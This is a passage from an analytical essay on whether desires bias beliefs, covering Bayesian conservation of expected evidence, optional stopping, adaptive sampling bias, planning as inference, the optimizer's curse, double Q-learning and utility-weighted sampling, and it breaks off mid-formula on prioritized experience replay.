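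This assumes that the engineer doesn't change her mind about what a test shows once she sees the result. Jeffrey points out in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that updating in this way is right only if the evidence bears on the hypothesis just as the reasoner thought it did beforehand. Suppose she accepts a pass at face value but blames a failure on the test rig and ignores it. Her probability that the design is sound then rises to 0.913 after a pass and stays at 0.70 after a failure, so its average is 0.69 × 0.913 + 0.31 × 0.70 ≈ 0.85. She can now expect to become more confident, but only because she ignores failures.

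### Stopping when the answer is welcome

The equation also limits someone who keeps testing until she gets the answer she wants. Suppose the engineer wants to use a lighter bracket and gives it a 30% chance of being strong enough. She decides to keep testing until that probability reaches 90%, and then stop. However many tests she is willing to run, her chance of ever reaching 90% is at most one in three.

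To see why, let S be the event that she stops at 0.9 or above. When she stops, she thinks it at least 90% likely that the bracket is strong, so

P(strong and S) ≥ 0.9 × P(S).

But "strong and S" can't be more probable than "strong", which has probability 0.3. Therefore P(S) ≤ 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3.

The limit is much tighter if the bracket is in fact too weak. When she stops, she gives that possibility at most 0.1, so P(weak and S) ≤ 0.1 × 1/3 = 1/30. The prior probability of a weak bracket is 0.7, so

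P(S | weak) ≤ (1/30) / 0.7 = 1/21,

or a little under 5%. With a stopping point of 0.99 instead of 0.9, it would be at most 1 in 231.

She can get very close to these limits. If she has an endless supply of tests and each moves her probability only slightly, her probability that a strong bracket is strong will eventually reach 0.9, and the same will happen for about one weak bracket in 21. Her overall chance of reaching 0.9 is then about 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/21 = 1/3. A probability of 0.9 already allows for these weak brackets, since she expects one in ten of the brackets that reach it to be weak.

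A colleague who is more doubtful about the bracket can use the same reasoning if he agrees with her about how likely each test result is for a strong bracket and for a weak one. If he gives the bracket a 5% chance of being strong, he will put her chance of ever reaching 0.9 at no more than 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/21, or about 9.5%. If they are both wrong about the tests, neither limit is guaranteed to hold.

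Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996), in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, asked when a Bayesian could design an experiment certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis. She can't do this if she updates by Bayes' rule on everything she observes and her probabilities are countably additive. Countable additivity means that, for any infinite list of possibilities of which at most one can be true, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

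Without this condition, a reasoner can know before seeing any evidence that it will make a particular hypothesis certain. Suppose a machine will print a whole number. Under one hypothesis, every number has some positive probability. Under the other, all whole numbers are equally likely, so each must have probability zero, even though the machine is certain to print one of them. Whatever number comes out, Bayes' rule makes the first hypothesis certain, because the second gave that number no chance. An engineer testing brackets seems unlikely to run into this problem, so for Byrnes's purposes the condition that matters is the one about updating on everything observed.

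### Free evidence and reasons to refuse it

An ideal reasoner can't expect to gain a more comfortable belief by avoiding evidence, and she will usually make worse decisions if she tries. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had already reached the result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson had published a forerunner of the argument in 1931.

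The proof compares the best action the agent could take now with the best one she could take after seeing the result:

Σ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) = maxₐ EU(a)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, and EU(a | e) is its expected utility once she has seen result e. The left side can't be smaller than the right because, whatever the result, she can still do what she would have done without it. If some results would lead her to do something better, she gains, as the engineer does from her stress test.

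Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule on evidence she is certain of. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a crack in poor light. The theorem also requires the agent to have definite probabilities and utilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it fails for agents whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, given the plausible decision theories for such agents. An engineer who would say only that the chance of a flaw is between 20% and 40% might be such an agent.

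Looking at the evidence must also not change the facts, and it must have no downside for the agent. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" as it stands and examines the proof's assumptions. The proof assigns value to acts in given states of the world, but not to knowledge itself. Someone halfway through a detective novel would rather not hear the murderer's name, even free of charge. Wheeler describes the traditional Bayesian reply that learning has a hidden downside in such cases, so they don't count as exceptions.

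Dread is a cost of this kind, which is roughly Fox's point about people who avoid tax letters. The stress test is worth 41 to the engineer, so if avoiding an unpleasant afternoon is worth 50 to her, she should skip the test. But she will still think the widget she ships has a 30% chance of a serious flaw. Ideal reasoners sometimes refuse to look, but refusing can't make them feel safer. Many people who leave the letter unopened do feel safer, and Good's theorem can't explain how.

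### Learners that keep a running average

Real learners often do something simpler than Bayesian updating, such as averaging their past results. This average becomes biased when past results determine how much more the learner samples, even though it records every result accurately.

Take a gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal chances, so that its true average is 0. A learner tries it once, tries it again only if it won, and then stops. Half the time it loses at once and records an average of −1. A quarter of the time it wins twice and records +1, and a quarter of the time it wins and then loses and records 0. Over many such learners, the recorded averages come to

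½ × (−1) + ¼ × (+1) + ¼ × 0 = −0.25.

If each learner continued until its first loss, the figure would be about −0.39.

The results themselves are balanced. Of every four learners, two win on the first try and two lose. The two winners play again and one of them wins, which makes three wins and three losses in total. But a learner that loses its first try stops there, so its average is based on a single bad result, with no later results to dilute it.

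*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) shows that learners that repeat what has worked become biased against risky and novel options, because they abandon some good ones after an unlucky start. This is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards would not sit even on a cold one. An observer might mistake this bias for a dislike of risk.

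Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general version for anyone who repeatedly chooses which of several options to sample, as in a clinical trial that moves patients towards the treatments that look promising. The average result for each treatment, even the best one, then tends to understate its true effect. The proof assumes that better results so far never make the experimenter less likely to choose an option, other things being equal. It also assumes that when he passes over an option, its exact results don't affect which of the others he picks. Many standard algorithms for balancing exploration against reward meet both conditions.

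In their simplest case, the experimenter tries two treatments on one patient each, then gives a third patient whichever did better, with ties going to the first treatment. If the treatments succeed with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, the bias in the first one's average is −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂, or about −0.06 when both work half the time. The bias depends on how much an early result affects the chance of trying the treatment again. In their simulations, the bias in the best option's average soon disappeared when the algorithm favoured options it had seldom tried. The bias persisted when the algorithm always chose the option with the highest average so far, because it sometimes stopped trying the best option permanently.

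The effect can occur even if the learner never stops sampling completely after a bad result. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner takes two samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner then takes ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. After the further samples, an initial average of +1 shrinks to 1/6 on average, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. The final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative average.

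A Bayesian allows for the number of samples. Suppose one plays the win-or-stop gamble without knowing the chance of winning, and starts with every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After an immediate loss it expects the next play to pay −1/3. After two wins it expects +1/2, and after a win and a loss it expects 0. By its own initial lights, these outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so its average expectation is

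½ × (−1/3) + ⅓ × (+1/2) + ⅙ × 0 = 0.

This is conservation of expected evidence again, which holds on average over all the gambles the Bayesian thought it might face. If every gamble is in fact fair, the three probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the average is −1/24. That is much smaller in magnitude than the simple learner's −0.25, but it isn't zero.

Even with the right prior, most Bayesians can be too pessimistic. In the gamble, half of them end up below 0 and only a third above it. Denrell proves that this happens for normal distributions whenever a more favourable first impression leads to a larger second sample. If the learners in his example are Bayesian, with a suitable prior and the same amount of noise, 53.4% of them end up with a negative estimate. This rises to 57.7% if the payoffs have five times the variance. The average estimate stays at 0 because the pessimists have seen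 less evidence, so their estimates are closer to 0 than the optimists' are.

These learners want high payoffs, so their desires determine what they sample, and that sampling biases their beliefs. The bias runs in the opposite direction from wishful thinking, because the learners end up underestimating the payoffs available. This supports the broad claim that desires influence beliefs better than it supports the claim about motivated reasoning. Denrell offers adaptive sampling as an alternative to motivated explanations. For example, a firm that hires fewer graduates from a university after a bad experience may keep underrating them without wanting to.

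The bias becomes wishful if the learner samples more after bad results. Someone who plays the gamble again only after a loss will record an average of +0.25. People tend to sample this way when they hope a claim is true. The engineer might accept a good test result but ask for a second test after a bad one, much as Thagard and Kunda's program required more evidence for undesired conclusions. So the direction of the bias depends partly on what the learner is choosing, since learners return to restaurants they liked but repeat tests whose results they disliked.

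### How a limited agent loses the protection

Choosing its own evidence doesn't bias the ideal reasoner, because it takes into account how each piece of evidence reached it. If the man in Byrnes's example would have found fifty stories about violent socialists whether or not his belief about socialists was true, finding them isn't evidence for the belief, and his probability shouldn't change. But if he forgets that he searched for the stories, he may treat each one as news he came across by chance that is 1.1 times as likely if the belief is true. Together they would then multiply his odds by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, raising a probability of 0.3 to 0.98. Each update is small and reasonable on its own, and he couldn't detect the mistake from his memory of the stories.

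Arguments that an agent thinks up for itself cause similar trouble even if its memory is perfect. The engineer may know that she went looking for reasons why her design would work, and still count each reason as if she had found it by chance. To correct for this, she would have to know how often she finds convincing arguments for false conclusions. Suppose that when she looks for a convincing argument, she finds one 90% of the time if the conclusion is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Finding one should multiply her odds by only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, whereas failing to find one should halve them. A more intelligent agent has to discount its own arguments more heavily, because it is better at constructing them whether or not the conclusion is true, and it may be slow to learn by how much.

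Thinking creates a further difficulty because the ideal reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows, so it never needs to think. The engineer may know the stiffness of the bracket and the speed of the motor without having worked out whether vibration will break the bracket. When she does the calculation, she learns something without observing anything new. Jeffrey, building on work by Daniel Garber, discusses a version of this difficulty that philosophers of science call the problem of old evidence. Scientists can become more confident in a theory when they discover that it explains a fact they have known for years, and ordinary Bayesian updating does not account for that discovery.

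The proofs above therefore don't cover an agent that chooses which calculations to do. Suppose the engineer gets a calculation wrong one time in ten, and checks it only if the answer is bad for her design. She will catch every mistake that counts against the design and none that counts in its favour. She could allow for this by trusting favourable answers a little less, but only if she notices her habit and has some idea of her error rate.

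People also misread the evidence itself. Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) estimated from choices in an experiment that participants misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their prior beliefs, and acted as if they had missed 28% of all signals. This is confirmation bias but not necessarily motivated reasoning, because participants may not have wanted to hold those beliefs. Such misreading can make a false belief stronger as evidence accumulates. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes a design is sound, and each test points the right way 60% of the time. If she misreads 19% of the unwelcome results as favourable, then 0.4 + 0.19 × 0.6 = 51.4% of the results will look favourable to her, so more testing will tend to strengthen her mistake.

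A mistaken theory of how the data arise can do similar damage even when the agent reads the data correctly. He (2018) models managers who interview candidates one at a time and stop when one is good enough. They commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting a good candidate to follow a bad one. Because interviewing stops at a success, the records that later managers study contain runs of bad candidates but no runs of good ones. These managers underestimate how often bad runs occur by chance, so they conclude that the pool of talent is worse than it is. They then lower their standards, which makes the next records even more surprising to the managers who study them. The gambler's fallacy is their only error, and they have no reason to suspect it.

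All of these failures can occur without a desire to reach a particular conclusion, though desire can make any of them worse by affecting what the agent searches for and when it checks. It also seems possible to reduce each of them. For instance, an agent could keep a record of its searches or measure how often its arguments turn out to be wrong. Byrnes's argument requires that doing this thoroughly enough be impractical for a capable agent, and the mathematics doesn't show whether it is.

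### Whether calling the evidence sufficient takes a value judgment

Some philosophers argue that values enter science simply because every inquiry has to stop somewhere. Many earlier philosophers conceded that values influence which problems scientists study and which ideas occur to them. According to Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, they still tried to keep values out of the "context of justification", where scientists decide what the evidence supports. This distinction resembles the one between steering inquiry and distorting belief.

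Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that science can't keep values out. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and no evidence ever proves one completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner says we would want high confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison, but would settle for less confidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded, before the first atomic explosion, that the blast wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

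In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) accepted much of this reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if accepting hypotheses requires value judgments, scientists shouldn't accept them. They should assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey. If the scientist accepts or rejects the batch, the verdict will be wrong for one of them, but both can use the same probability.

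The same is true of the engineer's widget. After the stress test, her probability of a flaw is 0.087, and this doesn't depend on how the widget will be used. Whether she should ship it does. If a working widget is worth 100 and a flawed one costs 200, she should ship if the probability is below 1/3, so she ships. If the widget is going into an aircraft and a flaw would cost 2,000, she should ship only if the probability is below about 0.048, so she doesn't.

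Rudner had anticipated the reply. He said that to settle on a probability of 0.087, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that the evidence supports that figure, and that accepting it, like accepting any hypothesis, requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. He admitted that Rudner's objection was among the weightiest against his view and that the difficulties might be fatal to it. It also troubled him that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without a degree of confirmation. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, and completes Rudner's argument about probabilities by distinguishing private from public decisions.

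Even if Rudner is right, the values he has in mind concern how bad a mistake would be, and they give nobody a reason to believe what would be pleasant. Fear of a crash should make the engineer demand more evidence that the widget is sound, but she shouldn't settle for less evidence to avoid redoing the work.

The rejoinder is stronger against a limited reasoner, because giving a probability means deciding to stop working on it. An ideal Bayesian can stop at any point, and its probability will be right for the evidence it has. The engineer, however, might estimate the chance of a flaw by simulating the widget repeatedly and counting the failures. If she stops as soon as the proportion of failures looks acceptable and reports that proportion, her estimates will be too favourable on average, like those of the gambler who plays again only after a loss. Denrell points out that the bias disappears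 if the learner fixes the number of samples in advance, but he adds that it would make little sense to keep sampling an option that early trials have shown to be much worse than the others. An engineer who followed that rule strictly would spend as much computing time on hopeless designs as on promising ones.

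## Planning that starts from the wanted outcome

An agent that had to assume success in order to plan could end up with biased beliefs, even if it never chose its own evidence. Several comments on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggest that planning works roughly this way. If they are right, this bias might be harder to remove than one that comes from attention, because every capable agent has to plan.

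### The thermostat argument

The commenter who brought up thermostats designs control systems. A controller that keeps a room at 20°C estimates the temperature from its thermometers and a model of the room, then sets the heater. The commenter points out that it will always predict 20°C for the next moment, because if the prediction were any lower, the controller would add heat until the prediction reached 20°C. The only exception is when the heater is already at full power, which engineers call saturation. The commenter thinks the same is true of anything that acts on the world, which makes motivated reasoning a natural by-product. This is supposedly why coaches tell players that they have to believe they can win.

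Another reader replied that choosing an action requires a separate prediction for each option. Suppose the room is at 18°C, and the controller predicts 17°C with the heater off, 18.5°C on low and 20°C on high. It can pick "high" because these predictions differ. If it predicted 20°C for every setting, it would have no basis for choosing.

The control engineer answered that most controllers don't compare options like this. Thermometers take seconds to settle, but the heater needs adjusting many times a second, so the controller keeps correcting a single running estimate of the temperature and chooses the output that brings the next estimate to the target. Even a simple switch that turns the heater on below one temperature and off above another works only if the prediction built into its design is right.

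That may be a fair account of controllers, but it doesn't show that the target distorts the prediction. The target affects the heater setting, and the prediction follows from the setting. If the model of the heater is accurate, the room will reach 20°C. Our widget engineer is likewise right to expect her bracket to hold after she decides to make it thicker.

The controller forms a false belief when the heater is weaker than its model assumes. If full power brings the room only to 19°C, the controller will keep wrongly predicting 20°C. It may also request more and more power, and perhaps damage the heater. The commenter compares this to people who keep trying something that can't work. Adding the heater's limit to the model fixes the problem, because the controller then predicts 19°C and gets the room as warm as the heater allows. Similarly, a player who tries to score as many points as possible,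 instead of trying to win, no longer needs to believe they will win.

The other reader objected that a controller with a wrong model is only ignorant, whereas motivated reasoning means setting aside knowledge one would normally use. The control engineer replied that the motivation enters at a higher level, when something keeps bad news from the part that acts so that it won't stop trying. This seems to be a real problem for some people, but it comes from having a goal that makes bad news paralysing. In the engineer's example, more accurate beliefs lead to better control.

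### Assuming success and inferring the actions

There is a branch of mathematics in which an agent does plan by assuming success. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains how it works. Each step of a plan gets an invented yes-or-no variable that means "this step was optimal", with

P(optimal | state, action) = exp(reward).

Rewards here are zero or negative, so the result is a proper probability. The agent supposes that every step was optimal and works out which actions it probably took:

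P(path | success) ∝ P(path) × exp(total reward)

A path is a whole sequence of states and actions. The method appeals to researchers because it lets them plan using their many methods for probabilistic inference. It works well if the result of every action is certain, because the path with the most reward is then the most probable.

It goes wrong when results depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket wins 1% of the time, and that "success" has probability 1 after a win and 0.1 after a loss. Then

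P(win | success) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.01 / 0.109 ≈ 0.092.

Assuming success raises the estimated chance of winning from 1% to about 9.2%. Of every 1,000 tickets, 10 win and 990 lose. All 10 winners and 99 of the losers count as successes, so 10 of the 109 successes are wins. The 9.2% figure is correct for tickets that turned out to be successes, but it is a bad forecast for a ticket someone is about to buy.

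The error can change what the agent does. In Levine's scheme, a 0.1 chance of success corresponds to a reward of ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30, so the ticket's true average reward is 0.99 × (−2.30) ≈ −2.28. Conditioning on success instead gives the ticket a value of ln 0.109 ≈ −2.22. If the agent could keep its money for a certain reward of −2.25, it would wrongly buy the ticket, whose true average reward is lower.

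The mistake can be disastrous when the stakes are higher. If an action has an even chance of a reward of 0 or −100, its average reward is −50, but this method values it at about ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The agent would therefore take that gamble to avoid a certain loss of 1. Levine explains that the calculation treats the agent as if it could influence chance as well as its own actions, so it assumes the bad outcomes won't happen.

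His repair is to hold the probabilities of outcomes given actions fixed and let the assumption of success change only the actions:

P(path) = P(first state) × product over steps of [π(action | state) × P(next state | state, action)]

Only π, the agent's rule for choosing actions, may change, so the ticket's chance of winning goes back to 1% and the gamble's value goes back to −50. The agent now maximises its average reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

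To use this repair, an agent has to know which things it controls. Another comment on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests that brains plan in roughly this way but are careless about marking which things they control. The man playing *Civilization* at ten in the evening can choose whether to stay up, but not how tired it will make him. If his brain treats both as adjustable, it can reconcile "I'll keep playing" with "I mustn't be tired tomorrow" by lowering its estimate of how tiring a late night is.

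Another comment mentions diffusion planning, in which a program starts from random noise and refines it into a plan. The commenter suspects that when one model relates observations, actions and outcomes, working back from a wanted outcome to an action is hard to separate from working back to a convenient fact. Both comments are speculative, and this commenter admits to being sloppy, but they describe a way planning could distort beliefs without any selective search for evidence.

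The widget engineer could apply the labels easily in most cases. She chooses the bracket's material but not the strength of steel. It's harder to say how much control she has over whether a colleague finishes his part on time. An agent that directs its own thinking has to apply the same labels to its thoughts. It can choose whether to think about vibration, but not whether vibration will break the bracket. If it treats reaching the conclusion "the bracket will hold" as an action, the repair won't stop it from choosing that conclusion.

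The agent also has to keep revising the outcome probabilities as evidence comes in, because *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes reinforcement learning as learning to control an unknown system. But the agent's plans must not change those probabilities. Byrnes's picture of the brain already separates learning from evidence and planning in this way. A designer who copied it would get most of the repair with little extra work, though the agent could still choose what its world model learned from.

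### Whether all thinking is wishful

Kruglanski, Jaśko and Friston go further in *All Thinking is 'Wishful' Thinking* (2020), arguing that motivation is indispensable to how people form beliefs. They reject the usual view that motivation and cognition compete. Part of their case comes from active inference, a theory that Friston, a neuroscientist, developed. In this theory, an agent perceives and acts to reduce the mismatch between its internal model and what it senses, and its preferences enter the model as expectations.

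Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, illustrate this with someone who wants coffee. Her model predicts that she is drinking coffee. She isn't, so there is a prediction error, and she acts until a hot cup in her hand removes it. Looking through the cupboards and drinking the coffee are both wishful in this sense. They stress that "wishful" is not a criticism here, since a person can "wish" for doom and gloom and go looking for it.

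Most of this is about how motivation steers inquiry. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* summarises the argument of Kruglanski and colleagues with an example about exam grades. A student who thinks he did well goes to see his posted grade, while one who thinks he failed goes to get something to eat. Motivation affects which of them learns his grade, much as it does with the unopened tax letter.

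Showing that desire distorts belief would require comparing people who have the same evidence. If two people search the same kitchen, one desperate for coffee and the other indifferent, the desperate one will probably open more cupboards. Her belief is distorted only if, after they have both seen the same empty cupboards, she thinks the last one is more likely to contain coffee than the other person does. The claim that all thinking is wishful doesn't imply that she will, because it would also apply to the ideal engineer, who runs a stress test because she wants a working widget but whose probability of a flaw is exactly right.

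Fisher and Hohwy do think real biases follow. Reality limits wishful thinking, because wanting coffee won't produce any in a house that has none. But they expect a wishful agent to seek out observations that confirm what it already believes, so its false beliefs last until something contradicts them strongly enough. For example, someone may make coffee with boiling water for years and enjoy it, falsely believing that the temperature doesn't affect the taste.

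They also cite research in which people learned more from good news than from bad. That would be distortion, but it doesn't follow from having goals, since an agent could learn equally from both and still look for coffee.

Fisher and Hohwy also cite studies that found optimism in animals, including rats, horses, bees and fish. These studies may not settle Byrnes's question about whether a mouse can reason in a motivated way, because an animal can act optimistically without overrating its chances. Researchers often test whether an animal treats an ambiguous cue as a sign of something good. Suppose a rat has learned that a high tone means food and a low tone means none, and it goes to look after hearing a tone in between. If the rat values the food at 10 and the effort of the trip at −1, it should go whenever the chance of food is above 10%, so the trip doesn't show that it overrates that chance.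 Fisher and Hohwy suggest that optimism may reflect a preference for taking opportunities over missing them, in which case it needn't be irrational.

Some critics object that active inference has no proper place for desire because it describes agents entirely in terms of belief. Krupnik (2025) replies in *Born to act* that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary and that desire is itself a kind of inference. If so, it is trivially true that desires affect beliefs. But a designer would still need to know whether wanting coffee makes an agent too confident of finding it. The agent's model would have to distinguish "I will be drinking coffee" as a goal from the same sentence as a forecast, which is the labelling problem again.

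### Overestimating the plan that looks best

An agent can also become too optimistic without assuming success, by comparing plans and choosing the one that looks best. Suppose the engineer has ten designs, all worth 0, and the errors in her estimates of their value are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each estimate is right on average, but she picks the design with the highest estimate, which is on average about 1.54 too high.

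*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its figures, which Ben-Haim reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), the average disappointment is 0.85 with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It keeps growing slowly, to about 2.5 with a hundred options and 3.2 with a thousand. An agent that can think of more plans will therefore overestimate its favourite by more, unless its estimates also improve.

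The proof is short. Write V for an estimate and v for a true value, and let c be the plan she chooses and b the plan that is really best. Then

V(c) − v(c) ≥ V(c) − v(b) ≥ V(b) − v(b).

The first step holds because no plan is truly better than b, and the second because no plan looks better than c. Her errors don't affect which plan is truly best, so V(b) − v(b) averages zero. Her disappointment, V(c) − v(c), therefore averages zero or more.

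Ten equally good designs are an extreme case. The problem shrinks when one option is clearly better, because she will usually pick it despite her errors. The average disappointment is 0.54 when three options are truly worth −1, 0 and 1, and falls to 0.21 when they are worth −2, 0 and 2. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation mistake that had originally given 0.22 and 0.05. Errors that the options share also do less harm. If she overestimates the strength of a steel used in all ten designs, every design looks too good, but the mistake doesn't affect which one she picks.

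This bias is in the same direction as wishful thinking, unlike the bias of learners who avoid options after a bad first experience. The engineer needn't be attached to any design or want to believe anything in particular. She wants a good widget, and her search for one leads her to designs she has overrated. One comment on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests that motivated reasoning might arise whenever one part of a mind generates proposals and learns to exploit mistakes in how another part evaluates them. The optimizer's curse shows that even if the generator learns nothing, its proposals will benefit from those mistakes as long as the agent keeps the ones with the highest scores.

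Still, it is a bias only if she takes her estimates at face value. Smith and Winkler recommend combining them with a prior by Bayes' rule. Suppose the designs' true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so do her errors. She should then halve each estimate. The highest of ten estimates will average about 2.18, so after halving she will expect about 1.09 on average, which matches the average true value of the design she picks.

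This correction can improve her choice as well as the accuracy of her estimates. If she rates a familiar design at 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25, and a novel one at 2 with an error variance of 1, the same prior shrinks the first rating to 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and the second to 2 × 0.5 = 1. She should then build the familiar design, even though she first rated the novel one higher.

Ben-Haim points out that the difficulty is knowing where to get the prior. Her estimates can help supply it. If her errors have a variance of 1 and her estimates of many designs have a variance of about 2, roughly half of that variation comes from real differences between the designs. Methods that estimate a prior from the data in this way are called hierarchical. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers used them. They work less well for an original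 idea, which has few similar ideas to compare it with.

Reinforcement learners can have the same problem in a worse form. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. For that second value, it uses the highest of its current estimates, which tends to be too high, and the error carries into later estimates. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) describes how these errors can spread and accumulate.

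Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, demonstrated this with roulette. The learner could make any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or leave the table, which paid $0. After 100,000 rounds, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. Each round updated all the options, so the learner hadn't chosen its evidence selectively. Giving more weight to recent results lowered the values to about $9.60, still far too high.

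Van Hasselt's remedy keeps two sets of estimates, trained on separate experiences. The agent uses one set to pick the action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value. A chance error that makes an action look too good in one set is unlikely to appear in the other, and in the roulette experiment this largely removed the problem. He argues that the method needs no more data than Q-learning, since the agent can use both sets when choosing what to do. This is an awkward example for Byrnes's claim, because the method reduces a bias caused by seeking value, with no obvious loss of sample efficiency.

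But the repair can underestimate the best value available. Suppose one design is worth 1, another is worth 0, and the first set of estimates picks the better one 80% of the time. The second set's estimate of the chosen design will average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. That is the correct average for the chosen designs, but the best value available is 1. Van Hasselt says the method is "not a full solution", and *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) reports experiments in which replacing overestimation with underestimation didn't always help.

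Better performance also doesn't necessarily mean much better estimates. In van Hasselt's other experiment, a learner had to find its way across a small grid while collecting random rewards. After 10,000 steps, double Q-learning was earning much more reward than Q-learning, but its estimate of the best value at the starting square was hardly more accurate.

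## What an agent loses when value does not guide its thinking

To prevent motivated reasoning, a designer could stop an agent's values from having any influence on what it thinks about, so that it considers possibilities at random or by a fixed rule. Or she could let its values guide its attention and remove only whatever pushes its conclusions away from the evidence. Byrnes expects an agent to lose a lot if desires are kept out of its beliefs, but how much it loses may differ greatly between these two remedies. Researchers have measured something close to both losses, mostly in small simulated tasks and video games.

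### Imagining outcomes by how much they matter

An agent considering a risky action usually can't examine every possible outcome, but it can imagine a few and average how good they would be. Suppose the engineer could ship a widget that has a 99% chance of gaining her 5 and a 1% chance of losing her 1,000. On average, shipping is worth

0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05,

so she shouldn't ship. But if she imagines ten outcomes, each with its real probability, the chance that none of them is the disaster is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Nine times in ten, she will conclude that shipping is worth +5.

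Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, suggest that people get around this by imagining extreme outcomes more often than they occur. In their model, utility-weighted sampling, the agent imagines an outcome o with probability

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − ū|,

where p is the outcome's real probability, u is its utility, and ū is the average utility of the action. For the disaster, this product is 0.01 × 994.95 ≈ 9.95. For the gain, it is 0.99 × 10.05 ≈ 9.95. The engineer therefore imagines the disaster half the time.

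She then has to correct for having imagined it so often. Importance weighting does this by multiplying each imagined outcome by p/q, which is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for the disaster and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for the gain. Her estimate is now right on average:

0.5 × 0.02 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1.98 × 5 = −5.05.

With ten weighted samples, she correctly decides against shipping whenever at least four of them are disasters, which happens about 83% of the time. With ten plain samples, she decided correctly 10% of the time.

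If she forgot the weights and treated her imagination as a record of how often things happen, she would put the chance of disaster at 50% and the value of shipping at −497.5. The same ten thoughts can support a good decision if she corrects for how she came to have them, or a wildly false belief if she doesn't. The man who forgot how he found his fifty stories about socialists made the same mistake.

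The benefit of weighted sampling grows as disasters become rarer or worse. Lieder and colleagues consider a game of Russian roulette in which death has a one in six chance and a value of −10⁹, while survival brings a small thrill. An agent using plain samples needs 51 of them to refuse the game at least 99.99% of the time, but one weighted sample is enough. If the chance of death is one in a million, the agent needs almost 700,000 plain samples for an even chance of noticing the danger.

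The formula contains ū, the number the agent wants to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest using the average utility from similar past decisions, or zero if there are none. With zero, the engineer would imagine the disaster about two thirds of the time, and weights calculated from that figure would still correct for it in the long run. Their method also deliberately leaves some bias in small samples so that estimates vary less. In Russian roulette, a single weighted sample will almost always give a value of −10⁹, which is about six times worse than the true average but still leads to the right decision.

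Lieder and colleagues also tested whether people overestimate extreme events. They asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. Among the 78 who passed the attention checks, overestimation tended to rise with extremity (a rank correlation of 0.46). They overestimated suicide by 927% but divorce by only 27%. This may be partly because extreme events are also rare, which leaves more room to overestimate them than common events such as headaches. But Lieder and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which people overestimated extreme outcomes compared with equally frequent moderate ones.

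An agent that ignored its values altogether couldn't sample this way, because the formula depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. To that extent, the model supports Byrnes. But the formula doesn't favor pleasant outcomes over unpleasant ones. The volunteers in the pruning experiment stopped exploring when they reached a large loss, whereas the formula would lead the engineer to think about the disaster because it would be terrible. This would help her by prompting her to look for flaws.

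### Replaying surprising memories

A program learning to play a video game can store its past moves and learn from them again. The simplest way is to pick stored moves at random. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, had the program replay surprising moves more often. They measured surprise by the temporal-difference error:

δ = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next situation) − (estimated value of the present one)

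Here γ is a discount on the future. If the program thought its position was worth 10, and its next move brought no reward and led to a position worth 3 after discounting, then δ = −7. It replays memory i with probability

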